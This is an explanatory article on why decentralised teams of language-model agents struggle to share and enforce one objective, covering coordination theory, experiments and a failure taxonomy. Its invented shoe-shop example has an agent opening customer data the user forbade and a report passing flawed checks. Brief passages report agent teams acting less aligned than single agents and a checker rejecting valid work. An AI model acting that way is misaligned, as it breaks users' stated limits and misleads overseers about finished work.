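# Decentralised AI agent systems without a common objective: why a shared goal is hard to enforce and what could supply one

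## What it means for a group of AI agents to have no overall objective

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and software tools carry out the decision. A multi-agent system runs several agents on connected work. For example, one agent might read the literature while another writes code and a third tests it. Multi-agent systems are an old branch of computer science, and earlier ones used explicit mechanisms, such as formal message languages and utility functions that assign a number to each outcome. With language models, designers often replace those mechanisms with a paragraph of instructions in plain English. If there is also no central program to assign and check the work, the group can end up with no overall objective, or with one that is stated but not enforced.

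"Objective" here means an *objective function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score so that one can compare outcomes and improve on them. "Organise a good conference" is a goal but not an objective function, because it does not assign scores to outcomes.

### Agents and the ways to connect them

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) describes an agent as having four parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a set of tool calls it can make (such as searching the web or running code), a memory, and a decision function that turns the history so far into the next action. The history starts with only the task description. In each turn of a loop, the model reads the history, writes out some reasoning and picks a tool call, the tool returns a result, and the program adds the call and its result to the history. When the history outgrows the context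 window, the amount of text the model can read at once, the program truncates it.

The instructions that a designer gives the model are its *prompt*. They often include a role, such as product manager or engineer, which *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) calls the agent's profile. The user's goal also reaches the agent as text, and every later search result and message is added to the same history. The basic loop has no way to check an action against the goal other than the model's own reading of that text.

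A group of agents needs some way to decide who does what. An *orchestrator* is an agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. According to *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in agent systems, it also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. In some designs it can also overrule the other agents. Kim and colleagues compare four arrangements, two of which have an orchestrator.

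| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the group reaches a result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent with an aggregator only | The aggregator joins the outputs together without comparing them |
| Centralised | The orchestrator with each agent | The orchestrator divides the task, reviews the work over several rounds and combines it |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | The agents debate in rounds and form a consensus |
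| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each agent, and some agents with each other | The orchestrator directs the work while agents also swap findings |

Kim and colleagues built their systems for a controlled experiment, so their decentralised version is very tidy. More broadly, a *decentralised system* is any group in which no single agent or program assigns the work or decides for the rest. Agents that edit the same files can qualify even if they never exchange messages. When agents in a decentralised group do exchange messages, they have to use the same ones to share findings and to steer the work, which are separate jobs in a system with an orchestrator.

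*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) reports that most language-model teams rely on central control, with a workflow that the designer fixes in advance.

### The objective of the whole and the objectives of the parts

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer distinguished a "world utility function", which rates the possible histories of an entire system, from the reward functions of the individual agents in it. They wanted to find individual rewards that produce high world utility when each agent pursues its own reward. A related paper, *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, writes the world utility as $G(z)$, where $z$ is the joint move of all the agents, and gives each agent a private utility $g$.

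In that notation, $G$ is the *system objective*, the function that scores the result of the whole group, and $g_i$ is the *local objective*, whatever agent $i$ is trained, paid or instructed to achieve. The simplest way to link them is to set every $g_i$ equal to $G$, which the same paper calls a team game.

Most working groups are not team games, and they don't need to be. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that the parts of a system can have different goals and still count as aligned, provided each part's goal fits the system's goal well enough. For example, an agent that checks answers should care more about errors than the agent that drafts the answers. Problems start when an agent puts its local objective ahead of the system's goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a checking agent that rejects results that already satisfy the task,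 because it puts too much weight on accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. The checker is doing its job, but the team may never finish. We can call that a failure only if we have some idea of $G$, even if it exists only in the user's head.

### The missing goal function

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward, which someone must define before training starts. Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026), in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, argue that agents steered by prompts have no equivalent, because a prompt describes an intention in words but gives no quantity to maximise. They say that two such agents with opposed aims tend to slide, over a long conversation, into agreement that satisfies neither agent's stated aim. Neither agent can recognise that the conversation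 is going badly, and no signal corrects it. Liss and colleagues therefore blame the system's architecture rather than the model, and they propose an outside controller as a substitute for the missing reward.

The central claim holds up, but the contrast between reinforcement-learning teams and prompted language models is less sharp than presented. A reward corrects an agent during training. After training, a reinforcement-learning team may also run with fixed weights and no reward, relying on habits that the joint score has already shaped. Developers also commonly train language models on human preferences. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that this training usually reduces those preferences to a single number, with one user in mind. A prompted agent has therefore been shaped by an objective, but that objective is to answer one person well and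 doesn't cover what a group of agents produces together.

Nor does the gap come from language models as such. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) trains a team of language-model agents on one shared reward. At each turn $t$ the environment collects all the agents' responses, treats them as one joint action, updates the state of the task and returns a reward $r_t$. Training looks for the joint behaviour that maximises

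$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

the expected sum of rewards over $H$ turns, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This is a system objective in the full sense. The catch is that somebody must be able to compute $r_t$. For a program that has to pass known tests this is easy enough. For most of what people ask of agents, nobody has written such a function, and it is far from clear that anybody could.

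### Three different ways to lack a common objective

People use "no common objective" for at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

In some groups, nobody has written an objective for the whole. Bădică and colleagues describe experiments in which language-model agents played a coordination game, where players do well by making the same choice, and settled on shared naming conventions. No central agent picked the names, and no one had programmed them in. The populations developed strong collective biases even when the individual agents had no preference between the options. A group can therefore become orderly without any $G$. In these experiments, though, no user wanted a particular name, so the group could not choose a wrong one.

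Much more often, every agent in a team has a copy of the task, but nothing enforces it. Bădică and colleagues give the example of a prompt telling several agents that they are expert researchers writing a report on climate change together and should make it as complete and accurate as they can. The designer hopes that the agents will divide the labour and merge their results through conversation. In 2025, Bădică and colleagues judged that experimental support for this happening at all, let alone every time, was lacking. The agents share the same prompt, but each interprets it in light of its own history, and no one scores the joint report.

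In the remaining situation, the agents have different *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposal for a coordination protocol, describes two engineers, Alice and Bob, who each have a coding agent and share one repository. Alice's agent sets out to fix a bug in how the login code checks expiry dates. At the same time, Bob's agent decides to reorganise the login code to remove duplication, which touches the same files. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. The result may be an edit conflict, a silent overwrite or, worst of all, merged code that looks plausible but does not make sense. Each $g_i$ may be perfectly clear and each agent perfectly obedient. A better prompt for either agent would not produce a $G$, because Alice and Bob have not agreed on one.

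Whether agents share an objective is a separate question from who controls them. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* combines decentralised control with a common objective, since each agent responds to its own prompt but one reward scores them all. Yang and colleagues study the reverse case, in which control is centralised in a single assistant but the many users it serves have conflicting objectives. In one of their scenarios, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt the development of new models and draft an announcement to the company, while an engineer asks it to continue development and post updates to a personal blog.

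Yang and colleagues write the assistant's problem as maximising $\sum_i w_i U_i(a)$ within rules on authority and access, where $U_i(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to user $i$ and $w_i$ is that user's weight. The assistant has a system objective once somebody fixes the weights and the rules, as the researchers did in their tests. In ordinary use, often nobody has fixed them, and the model may then follow whichever request is worded most assertively.

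### Coherence and fidelity

A group of agents can lack coherence or fidelity, two failures that are easy to confuse. *Coherence* is the degree to which the agents' actions serve one goal, whatever that goal is. *Fidelity* is the degree to which the goal they pursue matches the one the user set, including any limits the user assumed but never stated.

Suppose a user asks four agents to organise a conference for 200 people on a budget of €40,000. One agent handles the venue, one the speakers, one the catering and one the publicity. They message each other constantly and settle on making the event as large as possible. The venue agent books a hall for 600, the catering agent orders 600 meals, the publicity agent fills the seats, and the bill comes to €90,000. The group is coherent because the agents' actions fit together, but it is unfaithful to what the user asked for.

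Now suppose that all four agents remember the 200 guests and the €40,000 budget but coordinate badly. Two of them notice that there is no venue yet, and each books a hall for €15,000, leaving €10,000 for everything else. The speaker agent confirms dates with one hall while the publicity agent prints the address of the other. This group has fidelity, because every agent was working for the conference the user asked for, but it lacks coherence.

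The coherent failure is harder to notice because the work looks good. In experiments reported in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents did but were less aligned. In a post on the work, Shen and colleagues stress that the agents in such a team may each have gone through alignment training and still act in misaligned ways together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group may lack properties its members have, and may have properties that none of them has. Testing each agent alone is therefore a poor guide to the group's coherence or fidelity.

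*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) borrows a related term from economics, "agency loss", for the gap between the outcome a principal intended and what the system actually does. Fidelity concerns only which goal the agents were pursuing, whereas agency loss also covers faithful agents that fail through bad luck or lack of skill.

It also matters whose goal a group of agents pursues. Liss and colleagues have two agents talk to each other, a financial firm's website assistant and a simulated visitor, and the "jointly optimal" outcome is that the visitor asks to speak to an adviser. The firm wants this outcome, but the paper distinguishes it from the best action for the visitor, who may prefer to use the planning tools alone. Whoever supplies a group's missing objective has to choose which principal it serves or find a compromise between several.

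### Why people build such systems anyway

One attraction of a system in which no agent controls the others is robustness. In their survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that a fault in one agent then has only a limited effect on the whole. They concede that resolving conflicts takes more computation and communication in such a system, and that it is harder to say who is accountable. The gain in robustness is also uncertain, because removing the orchestrator removes a single point of failure but can also remove a check that catches mistakes. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, errors tended to spread further in teams without a central check.

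The stronger reason is that agents can work in parallel. An orchestrator is a bottleneck, while agents that work from their own local contexts can run at the same time on separate devices. Each agent also needs less text in its context. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of searching software for security flaws, where each agent can search a different body of code at the same time.

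A designer who wants speed or robustness can still write a common objective $G$, if the task allows it, and train or reward the agents accordingly. Separate ownership is a more serious obstacle. Voice agents in the Qwen app and on Honor's phones already call restaurants to make bookings for their users, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists further cases, such as a procurement agent that bargains with a vendor for its company. The vendor would be foolish to let the buyer's agent run the negotiation. Each side could have its own orchestrator, and the two could talk to each other, but Qian and colleagues observe that this only moves the problem up a level, since nobody has authority over both orchestrators.

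## Why agents with the same goal can still fail to act on it together

Agents can fail to act together even if one user owns them all and each pursues the goal that user set, including its limits, so that every $g_i$ equals $G$ in the notation above. The goal may leave several plans open, and each agent has to act without seeing everything that the others know or are about to do.

### Choosing among equally good plans

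Suppose that $n$ agents succeed only if they all follow the same plan, that $k$ plans are equally good, and that each agent picks one at random without consulting the rest. The first agent can pick anything. Each of the other $n-1$ agents then has a chance of $1/k$ of picking the same plan, so

$$P(\text{all match}) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-1} = k^{1-n}.$$

If three agents each pick Friday or Saturday for the conference independently and at random, all three match one time in four, and with five agents and three dates, all five match one time in 81. They can fail to match even when none of them is selfish or mistaken. Rereading the goal more carefully won't help, because the user doesn't mind which day it is.

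If each of $n$ agents independently picks plan $j$ with probability $p_j$, the chance that they all match is $\sum_j p_j^n$, which is lowest when all the plans are equally likely. Language models favour some plans over others, and agents that run on the same model tend to favour the same plans, which makes a match more likely. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in a code repository, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

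That habit helps when agents need to make the same choice, but it is harmful when they need to split up a task. If three agents each pick one of three jobs at random, they will cover all three only $3!/3^3$ of the time, or two times in nine. If they all strongly favour the same job, they will nearly always leave the other two undone. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, over half set out to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could message each other throughout, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

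Agents that share a goal still need a way to break ties between equally good options, such as a message, a convention or a rule that the lowest-numbered agent decides. The goal itself does not supply any of these. Messages also have to reach the right agents. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), where the agents had competing preferences as well, most open models failed to reach consensus unless they could communicate with the whole group.

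### Planning when each agent sees only part of the situation

One message can settle a choice between two dates. Coordination is much harder when the work takes many steps and each agent sees a different part of the situation. The standard model for this is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. As Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it, a Dec-POMDP for $m$ agents consists of:

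- a finite set of states $S$, where a state is the complete situation at one moment, and a starting state $s_0$;
- for each agent $i$, a set of possible actions and a set $\Omega^i$ of possible observations;
- the probability $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^m)$ of each next state, given what all the agents do;
- the probability $O(o^1, \dots, o^m \mid a^1, \dots, a^m, s')$ that the agents receive a given combination of observations;
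- a single reward $R(s, a^1, \dots, a^m)$ for the whole team.

A local policy $\delta^i$ specifies what agent $i$ does after each possible history of its own observations. The task is to find the combination of local policies with the highest expected total reward over $T$ steps. These agents share a numerical, fully specified objective, so they have everything that was missing from most language-model teams in the previous section.

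Even when agents share a goal, finding the best plan is extremely hard. For one agent that sees the whole state, the planning problem is P-complete, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the problem's size. For one agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete and probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. It therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, and an exact method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

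An agent that sees one of two signals before each of four moves, and has two possible moves each time, can face $2+4+8+16=30$ different histories. It therefore has $2^{30}$ policies, about a billion, and two such agents have about $10^{18}$ pairs of policies. An agent working alone can condense its history into an estimate of the current state and plan from that. In a team, this estimate isn't enough, because the right move also depends on what the other agents have seen and what they will therefore do.

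The proof illustrates the same point with a puzzle about tiling a huge grid. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has. They lose a point if they have the same square and name different tiles, or if they have neighbouring squares and name tiles that don't fit together. The top-left square also needs a particular tile. The agents can be sure of losing no points only if they have worked out a valid tiling of the entire grid beforehand. They are like two suspects who will be questioned in separate rooms and must prepare a story that holds up whatever either of them is asked.

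The theorem concerns finding the exact best policy in the worst case, so a team may still find a decent plan easily on an ordinary task. Some restricted versions of the problem are also much easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem falls to NP-complete if the agents together see the whole state and neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what it observes. It falls to P-complete if they also share a single goal state and every action has the same cost. Without that independence, adding goal states leaves the problem NEXP-complete. A designer who can split a job into parts that don't interact therefore removes most of the difficulty.

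Communication can also remove this problem. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out that if messages use no resources, agents can tell each other everything all the time and need no subtler rule. But each message between language-model agents takes up room in the recipient's context window, and Anthropic observes that passing on context uses about as many of an agent's resources as acting on it.

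What the theorem does rule out is the idea that a shared reward turns a team into one large agent. Nor will a more capable model bring a fast method that works in every case. (The shared reward also leaves open which agent earned it, the problem of credit assignment.)

### What it takes to share a goal

In a Dec-POMDP, a planner can work out all the policies in advance. Most groups have to coordinate as they go, and a body of theory from around 1990 addresses what their members must believe and intend to do so. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) begins by contrasting a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate through signs and rules but are not a team.

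*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part for as long as the other does, and each knows that the other intends this. A may then realise that he doesn't know where B lives. His goal has become impossible, so he drops it and speeds off, leaving B puzzled. Or B may recognise a street, count the goal as achieved and pull over to enjoy the view.

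The convoy can break up even if neither of these things happens. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way. B may then be afraid to stop at all in case A misreads it, and this guessing about each other's guesses can continue to deeper levels.

Levesque and colleagues repair this with the *joint persistent goal*. It rests on mutual belief: each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Two agents have a joint persistent goal $p$, held for some reason $q$, under these conditions:

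1. They mutually believe that $p$ is not yet true, and that both want it to become true.
2. Until they mutually believe that $p$ is achieved, that $p$ is impossible or that $q$ no longer holds, they continue to mutually believe that each has $p$ as a *weak goal*.

An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing $p$, or if it has privately found $p$ to be achieved or impossible and now aims to make that mutually believed. An agent that discovers either may stop working towards $p$ only after it has committed to letting the other know. Neither agent may quit merely because it suspects that the other has. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* adds a way to enter such a commitment, through an explicit request followed by a confirmation.

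SharedPlans, a theory set out in its fuller form in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996), puts more weight on the plan. The members of a group with a collaborative plan must mutually believe in a recipe for the action, though the recipe may be incomplete. Each member must intend that the whole action gets done and that the others succeed in their parts. Each part needs its own individual or joint plan.

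Their main example is a dinner for which Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne and they make the dessert together. Kate needn't know how Dan layers his lasagne, but they must both know how they will make the dessert. They also can't both use the one pan at the same time, and if either sees such a clash coming, they have to talk about it.

Giving every agent the same prompt does not ensure that they can act on its goal together. Each agent has the goal, but it cannot tell from its own copy that the others received the same text. A designer can add a sentence saying that they did, but this only establishes what the agents share at the start. The prompt usually doesn't include a method the agents have agreed on or a duty to report.

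Suppose the venue agent in the conference example finds that every hall in the city is taken on the chosen date. It may reasonably give up and end its run, while the catering agent goes on to order 200 meals. Instructing agents in the prompt to report when they give up would take little effort and seems well worth trying. But the program may later delete a received message when it truncates an agent's history, so agents can lose a mutual belief they once had. Failures of this sort do occur in practice. For example, *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) examined 242 records of misaligned agent teams and found 39 failures that clearly arose because one agent did not keep track of what another knew or intended.

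The theories probably require too much, however. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show by example that agents can act jointly without full mutual belief. They define weaker variants and prove that one of them, which ties the belief to the agents' actions, is in a sense both necessary and sufficient for joint behavior. Designers therefore don't have to give agents endless layers of beliefs about each other's beliefs, but they still have to supply something beyond the shared goal.

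### Facts that never reach the group

All of this theory relies on communication, and several experiments have tested what happens when agents with a common goal are free to talk. Psychologists have used a task called the *hidden profile* on human groups since the 1980s. Four people choose between two job candidates. All four know three strengths of candidate A and one strength of candidate B. Each also knows one further strength of B that nobody else knows. Every member therefore sees A ahead by three strengths to two, although the group together knows five strengths of B.

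Human groups often fail to act together on a shared goal. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) summarises two reasons from earlier research. Facts that everybody knows come up more often in discussion than facts only one person knows, and people tend to bring up whatever supports the option they already prefer.

Anthropic ran such tasks on its own models in August 2026, with 400 episodes per model. In each episode, four agents discussed a choice between two options, in a scenario such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then voted. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes when the agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, compared with 17 to 36% when they ran on the other models. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

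That last figure rules out the simplest explanation, that the choices were too hard. The group held the decisive facts, and any one member could have used them. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would win three or four votes in 5 of 16 cases, about 31%. Most of these models scored about the same or lower.

Anthropic compares the result to human groups, where members never mention unshared facts or don't press them once a consensus has formed. It does not report how much each failure contributed to the result. It also says performance rose with the models' intelligence, but one model scored 85% and the rest scored 36% or below, which looks more like a sudden jump than a steady rise.

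The test comes from one company and covers only its own models, but the problem is not limited to them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of test with the same safeguards. A single agent can solve each task when it has all the facts, and accuracy before discussion is low, so a group can't succeed by luck.

Telling agents to trust each other more is only a partial remedy, because an agent that defers to any lone dissenter will solve more hidden profiles but also be easier to fool. In a companion test, Anthropic had an agent choose routes from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As that rate rose, accuracy fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

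### When a larger group splits into camps

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) at Harvard University and NTT Research tested whether larger groups of agents do better when each agent holds a piece of the evidence, as they should if more agents means more evidence in total. The program picks one of 28 national flags and shows each agent a crop covering a sixteenth of the flag's area. The agents have to name the country. In the main version, a randomly chosen speaker sends its guess and a one-sentence reason to a randomly chosen listener, and each agent remembers the last eight messages it received.

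In groups of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, average accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then declined. How groups failed also changed with size. Pavlova and Tanaka counted a run as a consensus if at least 85% of the agents agreed, and as polarised if two countries each had at least a quarter of the agents. They then varied both thresholds, which gives the ranges below.

| Agents | Correct consensus (%) | Wrong consensus (%) | Polarised (%) |
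|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0–52.6 | 26.3–34.2 | 13.2–23.7 |
| 16 | 50.0–52.6 | 0.0–10.5 | 18.4–44.7 |
| 64 | 36.8–42.1 | 0.0–5.3 | 34.2–55.3 |
| 128 | 37.8–40.5 | 0.0 | 56.8–59.5 |

Small groups often agreed on a wrong answer. Large groups rarely did, but they split between the correct country and another with a similar flag. In one example where the answer was France, 16 agents agreed on France, while 64 agents split between France and Peru, whose flag is also red and white. Groups of 16 reached a correct consensus no more often than groups of four, but they did better on average because, when they failed, it was more common for some agents to still have the right answer.

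Pavlova and Tanaka explain the split with a simple model in which some crops clearly favour the truth, some clearly favour the rival, and the rest are ambiguous. Agents with a clear crop mostly stick to their view, and the others copy what they hear. If a share $a_T$ of crops clearly favours the truth, a group of $N$ agents has no firm supporter of the truth with probability $(1-a_T)^N$. The same formula applies to the rival, with $a_R$ as the share of crops that clearly favours it.

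If about 29% of agents firmly support the truth and 16% firmly support the rival, the shares used for illustration, a group of four has no firm supporter of the truth a quarter of the time and no firm supporter of the rival half of the time. In a group of 16, those chances fall to 0.4% and 6%, so both camps are nearly always present. Neither can convert the other, and more talk only keeps the ambiguous agents moving between them. The model explains the camps better than the peak in average accuracy, which it does not produce with fixed shares. A peak appears, at 32 agents, only when the model uses the evidence measured in each run.

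A group's accuracy can depend as much on which agent holds a fact as on whether any agent holds it. In one eight-agent game using the German flag, Pavlova and Tanaka gave the same informative crop to one agent at a time and kept the order of conversations the same. Accuracy rose by 75 percentage points when a well-placed agent had the crop, but by only 13 when any of three others did. They ran each version only once, so the exact figures are unreliable. In a larger comparison, they gave better crops to one agent in eight. The average gain was 40% in groups of eight and about 17% in groups of 128, so a correction spreads less well as the group grows.

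When every agent could see every other agent's current guess, instructions to take those guesses seriously raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.81. In the pairwise version, similar instructions helped up to a point and then hurt, as agents picked up each other's mistakes. Adding a manager who saw all the reports but no part of the flag gave an accuracy of 0.57 or 0.48, depending on the model used as manager.

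Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying the results directly to working systems, and 16 is not a recommended team size. The peak is based on about 40 runs per size with one ageing model. They also consider a split less dangerous than a false consensus, because a divided group still contains agents that can correct it. But a split is still a failure for a user who needs one answer.

### Coordinating without messages

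Agents that cannot talk to each other can only guess what the others will do. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this with a number game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the sum equals a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't know the others' guesses or how many other agents there are.

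Agents that share a clear goal can still fail to reach it if they all reason the same way. Suppose ten agents each pick a number, and the numbers must add up to 183. If they all start at the midpoint, 25, the sum is 250. When told that this is too high, they all move to 12, and the sum is 120. Because they always pick the same number, the total is always a multiple of ten and can never be 183. Riedl simulated such agents, and they won only when the target was divisible by the size of the group. To win reliably, some agents have to keep their number while others adjust.

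Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended searching by midpoints. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told each agent to think through what others might guess and to complement them.

To find out whether the agents formed more than a collection of individuals, Riedl measured *synergy*, the information that several agents' moves give jointly but not separately. Two coin tosses are the textbook case: neither coin alone tells you whether the two match. One of his measures is

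$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess lies from an equal share of the target. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive $S$ means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate moves do, even with their contributions added together.

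Synergy appeared under all three prompts, so it is not a sign that agents are working together towards the goal. The evidence for synergy also depends on pooling the groups, since only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual significance test, no more than chance would produce. The prompts differed more clearly on a measure of how well the moves of three agents together predict the group's next error. This was indistinguishable from zero under the plain and persona prompts and clearly positive under the prompt that required agents to think about the others. Agents given that prompt also settled into more distinct and stable roles.

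Yet the groups did not win significantly more often. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy (overlap in the information the agents' moves provide) predicted success alone, although the two together did. The prompt's estimated effect on success through synergy fell just short of significance. The prompt changed how the agents coordinated, but whether that change helps in practice remains open. The evidence also comes from a single game, chosen because it isolates the need for agents to act differently from one another.

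Reasoning about other agents can even stop an agent from acting. When Riedl repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, some agents got stuck in endless loops trying to reconcile their own midpoint search with feedback that depended on the other agents' guesses.

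## How the user's task is lost when it is divided among agents

In the hidden-profile tests, every agent started with the whole goal. In working teams, often only one agent reads the user's request, and the others work from what that agent writes for them. Part of the request can then be lost without any agent deciding to ignore it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner of an online shoe shop asks four agents to find out why sales fell this spring and write a two-page report. She adds, "Do not use customer data." The first agent plans the work, the second gathers figures, the third looks for causes, and the fourth writes and checks the report.

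The trouble can start with *interpretation*. The owner uses "customer data" to mean anything the shop has recorded about individual shoppers. The first agent thinks she means only names and addresses, which would allow the order histories to be used. It could ask her, but it doesn't because the phrase seems clear enough.

The next stage is *division*, in which the first agent writes instructions for the other three. It passes the owner's limit on to the second agent, which will fetch the data. It tells the third agent only to identify the main causes of the decline, since analysis doesn't seem to involve choosing any data. Each set of instructions looks sensible, but the first agent has to pass a limit on to every agent that could break it, whereas it can give a subtask to just one.

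At the handoff, the second agent cautiously passes on only monthly totals and doesn't mention that it left out the order histories. The third agent finds the totals too coarse, sees the order histories in the shared folder and assumes that the second agent overlooked them. It opens them and discovers that regular customers over fifty have stopped buying. A one-line note from the second agent explaining why it left the order histories out would have prevented this.

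Agents also tend to trust what other agents send them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

During *merging*, the fourth agent turns the findings into prose. It includes the sentence about customers over fifty but omits the name of the file behind it. The agent then has to *decide that the work is done*. It checks the report against its own instructions for length (two pages), an explanation of the main causes, and figures consistent with the analysis. The report passes every check because the instructions came from the plan, which already lacked the limit.

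This team is coherent, since its parts fit together well, but it lacks fidelity. Having a planner in charge did not preserve the limit. Four agents that divided the work among themselves would have gone through the same stages, with more than one agent deciding what to pass on.

Small losses at each handoff compound. If each handoff preserves a given limit with probability $q$, independently of the others, the limit survives $h$ handoffs with probability $q^h$. At $q = 0.95$ and five handoffs, that is 77%. If the request contains four such limits, each lost independently of the rest, all four survive only 36% of the time. This calculation no longer applies if every agent can read the original request, which is a simple precaution, but each agent must still recognise that the limit affects its own part.

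### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

The shoe shop example is invented, but researchers have examined many records of real runs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) produced the list of failures that most later work uses, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Its current version draws on 1,642 traces, or complete logs of runs, from seven frameworks for building agent teams, with tasks that include programming and mathematics.

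Human experts first read 150 traces and developed the categories from what they saw. They revised the definitions until annotators working separately mostly gave the same labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model scored 0.77 against the human labels and then labelled the full collection.

| Group and share of all failures | Failure mode | What happens | Share (%) |
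|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement or limit | 11.8 |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5 |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7 |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out and an agent goes back to an earlier state | 2.8 |
| | Unawareness of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when to stop | 12.4 |
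| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2 |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear information | 6.8 |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.4 |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not share a fact that others need | 0.85 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what a colleague contributed | 1.9 |
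| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned it should do | 13.2 |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2 |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2 |
| | Incorrect verification | A check approves a wrong result | 9.1 |

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contribute several, so 11.8% is not the share of runs in which agents disobeyed the task. Figures from an earlier version (41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three groups) still circulate, for instance in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

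The table attributes less than 1% of failures to information withholding, but this is weak evidence that handoffs are fairly safe. An annotator can record withholding only if the log makes clear that one agent had a fact and another needed it. In the shoe shop, an annotator would more likely notice the third agent opening the forbidden file and label this as disobeying the task specification, although that agent never received the relevant part of the specification. The labels describe where a failure became visible, which may be several stages after it began.

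Cemri and colleagues' traces also come from old models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama), none newer than early 2025. Their list of failure types will probably stay accurate for longer than their figures for how common each type is. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the list to agents that run on three later models and compares failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification differed most between the two groups. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Deciding that the work is done therefore remained a weak point, though some runs succeeded despite incorrect verification.

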